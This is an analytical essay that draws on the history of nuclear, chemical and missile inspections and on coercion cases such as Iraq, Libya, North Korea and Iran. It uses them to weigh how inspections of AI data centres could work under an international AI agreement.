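In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes (1967) told the US Secretary of State that West German critics of the treaty feared IAEA inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. One politician also expected the Soviet Union to hamper West German research by alleging that civilian projects were secretly meant to produce a bomb. Western officials answered that a state could reject any individual inspector. Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, raised the idea of promising allies American support if anyone at the IAEA challenged their rejection of Soviet inspectors.

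Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, doubted that espionage was the main objection. The deeper grievances were that the treaty would keep West Germany permanently below Britain and France, and that Washington might have made a deal with Moscow at West Germany's expense. Inspection rules could do little about these grievances, but they could address the industrial worries. Several industrial states signed the treaty but waited to see the rules before ratifying it.

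A committee in Vienna began writing the terms for nuclear inspections in June 1970 and took 82 sessions. It limited routine inspections to the plant's records and to "strategic points", where inspectors can measure nuclear material as it passes. At a fuel factory, they might measure the uranium that arrives and the fuel that leaves, and compare both with the records. If a step in between is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate accounting boundary around it. The resulting IAEA model agreement also lets a state show sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna, and bars the agency from passing what it learns to other governments.

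The agreement even caps the inspectors' time. For a large plutonium plant, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant handling eight tonnes could receive at most:

30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,700 person-days

That is about seven inspectors every day of the year. Because inspection increases with the square root of a plant's size, a plant four times as large would get only twice as much.

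Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, judged that failure in the committee would have hindered ratification in several countries. In the same collection, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company welcomed the idea of treating the industry as a set of blocks that inspectors do not look inside. Both men had taken part in the talks and had reason to praise the result, but their governments did ratify, West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

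However, inspectors mostly looked where states told them to. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and each state may accept or decline it.

### The American offer to be inspected

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson responded to the complaint about competition by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear activities other than those with "direct national security significance". Carter (1978) wrote in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards* that the offer was meant to show that inspection would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Japanese diplomats had wanted more, and documents described by the Wilson Center, an American research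 institute, show that the foreign ministry considered demanding that the treaty impose safeguards on every party, including the nuclear powers.

Johnson's offer was voluntary, and the United States decides which plants go on the list and can remove them. The agreement entered into force in 1980. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* reports more than 700 inspections since 1981, at about 20 of the roughly 300 listed facilities. By December 2020 the agency was inspecting only one, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

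Cost explains most of this. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) points out that inspecting one more civilian plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons usually adds little or nothing to anyone's security. A 1996 estimate found that covering all nuclear material in the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA needed for its existing inspections. The agency has therefore tended to choose American plants for special reasons, such as their role in international trade or their usefulness for improving its methods, as the NRC explains.

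The American offer to accept safeguards on civilian nuclear plants achieved very little as verification, but it probably helped as a gesture. Ungerer wrote that the remaining fears of discrimination would disappear once the nuclear powers' civilian plants were under adequate safeguards. West Germany and Japan both ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the American agreement took effect, so they were relying on a promise. In 2013, some states were still asking for wider inspections of the nuclear powers.

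### Managed access and challenge inspections

The chemical weapons treaty has a much more intrusive provision, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, declared or not. Negotiators made this tolerable with managed access, under which the host and the inspectors bargain over access to each room and activity.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host learns the location of an inspection at least 12 hours before the team is due to land. It can dispute the boundary of the site but must provide some access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles, though they may not search people who leave.

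Inside, the host can remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances or their breakdown products are present. It can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud. Without this duty, managed access would only give the host permitted ways to obstruct inspectors.

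The United States added its own protections. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code allows the president to refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches, but it gives no state a general right to refuse inspections. The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there. Other governments could reasonably ask for the same exceptions, and a few refusals by large states would make challenge inspections largely ineffective.

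Managed access helped to get challenge inspections, a very intrusive right, into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined. No member is known to have demanded one since the treaty took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute or against a determined cheat.

### Votkinsk and Utah

The 1987 INF Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still legally made another missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. So up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made motors for a banned American missile.

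This arrangement, called portal monitoring, left the workshops private. It was also reciprocal, so each government could tell critics at home that it had received the same rights it gave. Each also knew that if it harassed visiting inspectors, its own inspectors would be treated the same way.

Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, reports that portal monitoring later fell from favour because it cost a lot for what it revealed, although on-site inspection in general proved cheaper than officials had predicted. The loss of secrets was harder to measure. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment looked for a comparison of the sensitive information gained and lost through inspections and found none. Krass doubted that one existed, because nobody could express the two in the same units. So even after years of missile inspections, there was no public estimate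 of the leakage that Coe and Vaynman call r.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Two former heads of the American inspection agency argue in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* that the treaty's later collapse had nothing to do with any failure of inspection. This seems right but incomplete. Russia developed its forbidden missile after the inspectors had left, and Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that Russia may have come to think the balance of forces had turned against it. But the date the inspections ended was one of the treaty's terms. An earlier dispute also showed how little inspectors can learn by monitoring a single gate. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States judged in September 1991 that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, in a case involving missiles in Eastern Europe, far from Votkinsk.

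### The failed protocol for biological weapons

Between 1995 and 2001 negotiators in Geneva tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft combined declarations of relevant laboratories, short visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. Hosts would have had wide discretion over what visitors saw. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. US officials argued that its measures would not catch a violator but would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

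Both objections could be true, even though they sound contradictory. In an example from the Foreign Service Journal, inspectors find a laboratory making botulinum toxin. They may be able to identify the toxin, but they usually can't tell whether it is meant for weapons or for protective research, which the convention permits. Negotiators could protect the host by restricting access to records and staff, but the records and staff are what might reveal the toxin's purpose. In a chemical plant, by contrast, the host can cover a computer without hiding sarin in the pipes from inspectors.

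Politics contributed too. The same American administration left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, while Russia, as Perkovich notes, was complying with it. A government friendlier to treaties might have kept negotiating in Geneva, but it would have faced the same problem of purpose, so the terms were a good part of the problem.

### New START

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, is a cleaner test because its terms stayed the same while the relationship got worse. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, the host covered its warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. The former agency heads wrote in Defense One in 2020 that such a count was impossible without people on site, and that the inspections were confirming Russian compliance.

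The pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia declined to resume them, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements. When the treaty expired in February 2026, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years.

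The same rules had worked for nine years, so the political relationship explains Russia's refusal better than the terms do. Still, the terms had a weakness, because reciprocity let Russia argue that it should not have to admit American inspectors if its own could not travel. Either side can easily stop an arrangement that depends on equal access by claiming that access has become unequal.

Perkovich argues that arms control can improve political relations as well as depend on them. According to former officials in Defense One, for example, their inspectors became a regular channel between the two militaries and could sometimes rebut worst-case estimates. That benefit ends when the visits stop, which is also when it would be most useful.

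### A rival, an international body or the host's own agency

A host that accepts inspection in principle may still care a great deal about who the inspectors are. Inspectors from a rival state have the strongest motive to find cheating, but also to collect unrelated intelligence. Those who work for an international organisation can be more neutral, though their home governments may try to use them. Inspection by the host's own agency puts its secrets at the least risk, but other states have little reason to trust the findings unless someone else checks the agency's work.

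Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors for 95 percent of the mechanisms and an institution's for 4.9 percent (apparently 3 of 61). In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4 percent (apparently 18 of 38). Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-state treaties.

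Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new inspectorate, modelled on the chemical weapons agency. They argue persuasively that two states can organise mutual visits, but a hundred states visiting one another would be chaos. The correlations can't show that institutional inspectors made any state more willing to sign, because the database contains only agreements that states concluded. The biological protocol, which also relied on an institution, is missing because states never concluded it. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent cases, since several often come from one treaty and many of the two-state treaties are between Washington and Moscow. Remote monitoring may be common among institutions because the IAEA and the test-ban organisation watch things that instruments can measure.

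Many regimes mix the three kinds of inspector. For a challenge inspection, the chemical weapons agency sends international staff, excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states, and provides for an observer from the accuser. In the nuclear system, each state keeps its own accounts and the IAEA verifies them with independent measurements. Ungerer considered it politically and financially important that a national system stood between the IAEA and plant operators. This arrangement lowered the agency's costs and avoided large differences in treatment between states inside a regional inspection system, such as Euratom in Western Europe, and states outside one.

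Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something similar for AI. National regulators would audit large data centres, and an international agency would monitor the regulators. In one version, auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about its task. In Malaysia, local officials would handle customers' data, which a Chinese customer might prefer to having an American inspector do it. But this would require Malaysia to train those officials and the United States to trust them.

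### The same terms in a data centre

Most of these terms have some equivalent for computing, but several protect the wrong thing.

| Question | Term in an earlier regime | Possible version for a data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rooms? | Strategic points fixed in advance | Loading docks, chip halls, power feeds and network rooms | Chips elsewhere on the site |
| Which logs? | Material accounts, checked by measurement | Chip register, job schedule and power readings; code for sampled jobs only | The operator writes most of them |
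| Which cables? | Monitoring at the factory gate | Links between groups of chips and links out of the building | Traffic is encrypted and models are easy to copy |
| Whose instruments? | The inspectorate's, after the host has checked them | The inspectorate's, with designs that both sides can test | Either side may tamper with them |
| What leaves? | Photographs and samples, with copies for the host | Test results and sealed records | Results can still reveal patterns |
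| Can the host veto inspectors? | Yes, but not once an inspection is under way | The same, with a limit on refusals | Few people are qualified |

Inspecting strategic points works in nuclear plants because plutonium has to come from material brought in. If inspectors know what went into a closed area and what came out, they know roughly what is inside. But a closed hall of chips can produce a new model with almost nothing crossing its boundary except electricity. Inspectors at the door could therefore enforce a limit on capacity but not on training.

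The Votkinsk arrangement has the same limitation. It would suit a chip factory or a data centre's loading dock, where inspectors can count bulky goods. Detecting a model leaving a data centre is much harder. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. Limiting the link to one megabit a second would stretch this to about three months, but a site serving millions of users needs far more capacity. An employee could also carry the model out on a drive, and the chemical treaty's rule against searching people would protect that employee from a search.

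Managed access would need even more rewriting. Logging off computers is a sensible precaution in a chemical plant, where they are incidental, but in a data centre it would remove the evidence. The host would have to hide customers' names and unrelated jobs while leaving inspectors enough information to identify each large workload. The 108-hour limit is also too long. At the rate used earlier, 29,000 H100s could perform 4.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than four times the draft treaty's limit, and an operator could delete the logs in minutes.

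Random selection transfers better because a small random sample is likely to include part of a large violation, which is also why sampling works on the record of a training run. If a forbidden job occupied 100 of a hall's 1,000 racks of chips, inspectors who chose 30 racks at random would pick at least one of those 100 about 96 percent of the time.

The operator could stop the job before inspectors reached the rack, so the inspectors would have to choose from records sealed before they arrived, as in the confidentiality-preserving checks described earlier.

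Inspection equipment is hard to agree on because a device that can read a data centre's traffic could also be used to steal it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate keeps custody of its equipment, while the host examines each item at the border and may exclude anything that doesn't match its approved description. A quick check like this would not find a hidden function in a network recorder. The parties could instead bring several identical devices, let the host take some apart, and install others chosen at random. This would reduce the risk to both sides, though any flaw in the shared design would remain.

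The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on what leaves the site would be easier to adapt to AI computing. Host staff take the photographs and normally the samples at the inspectors' request, and the host can keep duplicates. Analysis happens on site where possible. For computing, inspectors could read code on the host's premises and take home a signed result, with the host keeping a copy of everything that left, though these rules would not cover what inspectors remember.

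The chemical treaty strikes a reasonable balance on vetoes. A state can reject a proposed inspector within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, and can object later with 30 days' notice, but once it learns of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the matter goes to the treaty's executive council. AI would strain this system because many qualified engineers have worked for a company whose rivals they would inspect. A host could reject nearly everyone and have a good reason for each refusal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical agency already loses experienced staff because of its seven-year limit on service. A similar limit would worsen the shortage of AI inspectors.

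The chemical treaty also covers arrangements like the data embassy, where one state's facility is on another's territory. The first state exercises the rights of the inspected party, and the second must help the inspectors reach the facility. If the United States ran a data centre in Saudi Arabia under American law, American officials would negotiate access to the rooms and Saudi officials would provide visas and transport. These rules apply when both countries belong to the treaty. If only one belongs, it must take "all necessary measures" to secure access and, if it fails, demonstrate that it tried.

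### What a host without a leading AI developer gets from reciprocity

Reciprocity at Votkinsk gave each side similar access, since each had a missile industry that the other wanted to watch. Malaysia has data centres but no developer that competes with OpenAI or DeepSeek, so a right to inspect a cluster in Texas would be of little use to it. It might also lack the engineers to carry out the inspections.

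Malaysia might still value equal treatment, for the same commercial reason that West Germany and Japan did. If inspectors visited Malaysian sites but not those in Singapore or Texas, customers who cared about secrecy might take their business elsewhere. Malaysia would mainly want its competitors to face the same inspections. An international inspectorate could carry these out without Malaysia sending its own inspectors to Texas, and could employ some Malaysians.

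The American offer to accept nuclear inspections gives reason for caution about promises of equal treatment. The offer helped win other states' consent, but inspections under it later shrank to a single storage vault. That was tolerable because the main purpose of nuclear inspections was to stop new states from getting the bomb. An AI agreement could not exempt the leading powers in the same way, since the United States and China appear to hold about nine-tenths of the computing capacity and would insist on checking each other. Smaller host states would therefore have better assurance than West Germany had that the strongest states would also be inspected.

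Host countries such as Malaysia would have less say over inspections than the United States and China. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the two powers could each veto a challenge inspection on their own territory, and both would receive everything inspectors learned in Malaysia. The IAEA's model agreement forbids such sharing. A host with no AI secrets of its own but many foreign customers would probably value a rule against sharing inspection data with other governments more than any right to send inspectors abroad.

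## Acceptance under threat

Good terms help when a government is already willing to bargain. An unwilling government may still admit inspectors under coercion, which here means that another state obtains its consent by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses.

Coercion differs from persuasion, which involves no threat, and from conquest, which leaves the target no choice. American search teams could go almost anywhere in Iraq after the 2003 invasion because the government that had obstructed inspectors was gone. A hard bargain is closer to coercion, but the stronger side threatens only to withhold something the other never had. This distinction is less clear when a state has come to depend on a supply, because losing it then feels like a punishment.

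The kind of threat also affects whether the consent is legally valid. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void, but one obtained by economic pressure generally isn't. An AI inspection treaty signed under threat of air strikes might be void unless the Security Council had authorised the threat.

### What a coercive demand needs

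A demand for inspections needs a threat that the target believes and fears, terms that the target can meet without destroying itself, and a believable promise that compliance will end the threat. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) argues that scholars and governments have neglected the promise, and that it often conflicts with the threat, a problem Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma". For example, an army massing on a border makes an invasion look likely whether or not the target complies.

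A simple calculation shows the problem. Let p be the chance of punishment if the target refuses, q the chance of punishment even if it complies, H the harm the punishment would do and C the cost of complying. The target should comply if

(p − q) × H > C

Suppose H is 10 and C is 3. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the left side is 6 and the target complies. If the coercer then increases the pressure and p rises to 0.95 and q to 0.7, the left side falls to 2.5 and the target refuses, although the threat has become more credible.

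*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives several reasons why a target might expect to be punished even if it complies and the coercer is sincere. The same sanctions may punish both a weapons programme and human rights abuses, so that giving up the weapons brings no relief. The coercer can attach separate sanctions to each. Allies or legislators may want to continue the punishment, in which case the coercer has to show that it can control them. The target may also fear that a confession will reveal so much that it provokes new demands. Coercers can reduce that fear by showing the target how much they already know.

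Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and threats by stronger states in general succeeded 36 percent of the time. These figures probably understate the power of threats, because states that expect to give way often do so before anyone threatens them openly. Still, the American success rates are low for a country as strong as the United States.

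Four governments have faced long campaigns to make them accept weapons inspections.

| State | Demand | Pressure | Access granted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | End its nuclear, chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes, and prove it | UN sanctions, air strikes, threat of invasion | UN and IAEA inspections, with obstruction at sensitive sites | 1991 to 1998, then nearly four months in 2002–03 |
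| Libya | Give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Sanctions and the example of Iraq | Removal of equipment, then inspections | From late 2003 until the government fell in 2011 |
| North Korea | Account for its plutonium, later disarm | Sanctions, military threats, loss of aid | Inspectors at declared sites, mainly Yongbyon | 1992 to 2002, with gaps, and 2007 to 2009 |
| Iran | Limit uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections | Sanctions and threats of air strikes | Continuous monitoring and short-notice visits | In full from 2016 to 2021, then in shrinking form |

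### Iraq, which disarmed without being believed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to disarm before it would lift sanctions. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons that year, along with the records that could have proved it. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi officials expected a short inspection and then relief from sanctions.

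Iraq admitted to plans for a centrifuge plant and to weapons research at al-Atheer only after inspectors produced evidence. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, but still got no relief from sanctions. The following autumn, Saddam Hussein moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force an end to the sanctions, then backed down.

Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they left boxes of weapons documents on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face. At the time, the disclosure convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at hiding things and had more to hide. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

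American policy confirmed this. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official policy. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors that year, and they left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

Coe and Vaynman put more weight on Saddam's fear that inspections would help overthrow his regime. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons work also protected Saddam personally, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his protection. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to sites connected with this office.

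Pauly accepts that fear of a coup mattered, especially after 1998, but argues that Iraqi officials spent most of the decade looking for a way to end the sanctions. Both accounts fit the evidence, and they explain different behaviour. Doubt about sanctions relief explains why Iraq hid records of weapons it no longer had, while fear of a coup explains why it kept inspectors out of palaces. The disclosures of 1995 are weaker support for Pauly than they first appear, because an insider had just confessed, which gave Iraq good reason to talk regardless of what it had been promised.

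Events in 2002 also complicate Pauly's theory. Saddam readmitted inspectors as an American army gathered, even though Pauly codes the American promise as having little credibility. Pauly replies that Iraq no longer had a programme to give up. But Iraq did concede the access the Security Council was demanding, so a severe enough threat can evidently secure access quickly. The inspectors found no active programme, and the United States invaded anyway in March 2003.

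### Libya and what others learned from it

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after nine months of secret negotiations with Britain and the United States. The invasion of Iraq surely helped persuade Muammar Qaddafi. But according to Pauly, the invasion and Saddam's capture also led him to ask for more assurances, because he feared that Britain and the United States would disarm Libya and then attack it.

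British and American officials kept opponents of a deal out of the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from the smuggling network that had supplied Libya's nuclear programme, so Qaddafi knew that confessing would reveal little new. American aircraft soon carried centrifuge parts and weapons documents to Tennessee, and inspectors checked what remained. Libya's next government found chemical shells that Qaddafi had never declared.

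In 2011 British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. The NATO intervention began as a response to his attacks on an uprising and had nothing to do with the weapons agreement, but that might not reassure a government considering a similar deal. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming so that it could attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West.

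It is less clear how much this changed anyone's decisions. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons by then, and Khamenei allowed the talks that produced Iran's nuclear deal within four years of Qaddafi's death. Qaddafi had also given up less protection than it may seem, because Libya was still far from having a bomb. Libya's experience probably led other governments to demand better guarantees, and gave those that already wanted to refuse a good argument for doing so. The promise to Libya held for about eight years, but a state that opens its data centres to monitoring would need a promise that lasts longer, under future governments it can't foresee.

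### North Korea's expulsions

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. They soon found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, supporting its request with American satellite photographs. North Korea called the agency a tool of the United States and announced that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty, but suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect.

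The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed a great many people. That autumn, North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program in exchange for fuel and reactors, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

In 2002 President George W. Bush grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil", American officials accused it of having a secret enrichment programme, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. It readmitted some inspectors in 2007 in return for aid and the release of frozen money, but expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and none have returned.

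Both expulsions followed new pressure, but gentler treatment might not have kept the inspectors there, since North Korea had probably been cheating while they were present. It lost fairly little by each expulsion because it was already poor and isolated, and the threat of war was hard to believe while Seoul was exposed to retaliation. Pauly's policy brief *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* warns that pressing North Korea to disarm can even undermine efforts to deter it from attacking.

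### Iran, from the 2015 deal to December 2026

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment and to accept continuous monitoring at key plants and visits to undeclared sites. In return, the United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. Years of lost oil income had given Iran a strong reason to negotiate. But Pauly points out that Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, and credits the Obama administration with keeping the nuclear demands separate from disputes over missiles and foreign policy.

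The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and then began to restrict inspectors' access.

| Date | Pressure on Iran | What happened to inspections |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal and restores sanctions | They continue in full |
| February 2021 | Sanctions remain, and assassins have recently killed a leading nuclear scientist | Iran ends the wider inspections and withholds camera recordings |
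| June 2022 | The IAEA's board criticises Iran | Iran removes 27 cameras |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Iran suspends cooperation by law |
| September to November 2025 | UN sanctions return | Inspectors visit many undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones |
| February 2026 onwards | A second war, then a naval blockade | By autumn, inspectors can visit only the Bushehr power plant |

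Iran had been withholding answers from the IAEA long before Israel attacked it, so it wasn't simply reacting to outside pressure. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

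Inspectors were still working at Iran's main enrichment plants when the attack came. They had verified the stock of highly enriched uranium only days earlier, according to Odenheimer, Lowenkron and Motevalli in *Trump-brokered truce gains ground as nuclear watchdog seeks Iran access*. Iranian officials could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors had given Iran no protection.

Inspectors regained some access that autumn. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that they had visited many of the undamaged facilities. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed Khamenei.

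A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war and lead to a nuclear agreement within 60 days. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran said its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. The memorandum broke down over shipping within a month. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) describes how a dispute over control of the Strait of Hormuz led to Iranian attacks on ships, American air strikes and a renewed blockade. The dispute also ended the prospect of inspections, which is the kind of failure Pauly would expect when many demands depend on the same punishment.

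In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

Positions had hardened further by late November. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami,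 said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks.

The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They destroyed or crippled the three enrichment plants known to be operating in 2025, and in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran was rebuilding its damaged facilities. But the IAEA has since lost track of about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

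### Threats against data centres

Some proposals would enforce limits on AI in a similar way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival racing for lasting dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as air strikes on data centres. They think the leading powers are already vulnerable to such sabotage, and that knowing this could restrain them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by having its members agree in advance to such attacks on violators.

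Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to deter a dangerous project, which is easier than forcing a government to admit inspectors. A state can quietly refrain from a project, but opening a data centre to inspectors is a public concession that it has to keep making every day.

A usable threat would also need a clearer demand than "do not seek dominance". A limit on the size of training runs would be clear enough, but it would soon be outdated as equally capable models came to need less computing to train. The coercer would then have to lower the limit, making a second demand after the target had conceded the first. That would weaken any promise not to sabotage a target that complies. The promise would also be weak because a state that fears permanent defeat has a motive to sabotage the leader whether or not the leader admits inspectors.

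Covert sabotage can fail to pressure a state into accepting monitoring. If a data centre's operators can't tell an attack from a fault, they don't know that anyone is punishing them or what would make it stop. The saboteur can reveal itself, but then it risks retaliation.

In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a state can respond to the threat of an attack on its AI projects. It can harden and hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through openness and shared technology. Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival might attack because it wrongly expects an AI breakthrough to leave it defenceless. Inspections could correct that mistake, but a government that feels threatened may prefer to hide its data centres underground, where they are harder for satellites to find.

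Iraq did much the same after 1981, when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. Israel had made no public threat beforehand, so this was force rather than coercion. Pauly reports that Saddam gave the nuclear programme more resources, planned to bury future facilities and avoided foreign purchases that might alert spies. Israel first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989. Saddam had wanted a nuclear option before the bombing, but the bombing made the programme much harder to detect. In November 2026 Eslami likewise said that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

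A data centre would be easier to hit than a buried enrichment plant, since it needs cooling and a large power supply. But the effect of a strike might not last, because the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere or could move the work to other sites.

### Whether threats could move a nuclear-armed host

The United States and China, which dominate AI computing, both have nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the same RAND collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, bombing data centres in either country would risk nuclear war, so its government would have good reason to doubt a threat to do so. Threats of cyberattacks or sanctions are more credible but less frightening.

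Nuclear-armed states have made concessions under threat, most famously in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As American ships surrounded Cuba and American forces prepared to invade, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles and to let the United Nations verify the withdrawal. Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. But Fidel Castro refused to admit the inspectors to Cuba, so Soviet crews had to uncover the missiles on the decks of departing ships for Americans to count from aircraft and ships.

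That was a single withdrawal of visible objects from another country's territory. Permanent inspections inside the United States or China would be a much larger concession, and no one has obtained a comparable one by threatening a major nuclear power. If the two countries accept monitoring, it will probably be because each wants to inspect the other.

Threats could work better against smaller hosts. Malaysia has no nuclear weapons, trades heavily with both the United States and China, and could not easily withstand sanctions from either. An American demand to inspect a few large data centres might succeed if it were narrow and separate from disputes over tariffs or relations with China. Malaysia could also comply by closing the sites, and the chips might then move to a country that is harder for the United States to threaten.

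### Inspection data as a target list

Iraqi officials worried that a list of former weapons sites would be used as a target list. Iran now has the same worry. It has declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but by September 2026 it had not told the IAEA the plant's exact location, according to a statement by four Western governments, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Savage Minds newsletter article *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel.

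That accusation is unproven, and the attackers hardly needed inspectors to find the main plants, because Natanz had been publicly known since 2002 and Fordow since 2009. But inspection reports showed how much enriched uranium Iran had, which may have influenced the decision to attack.

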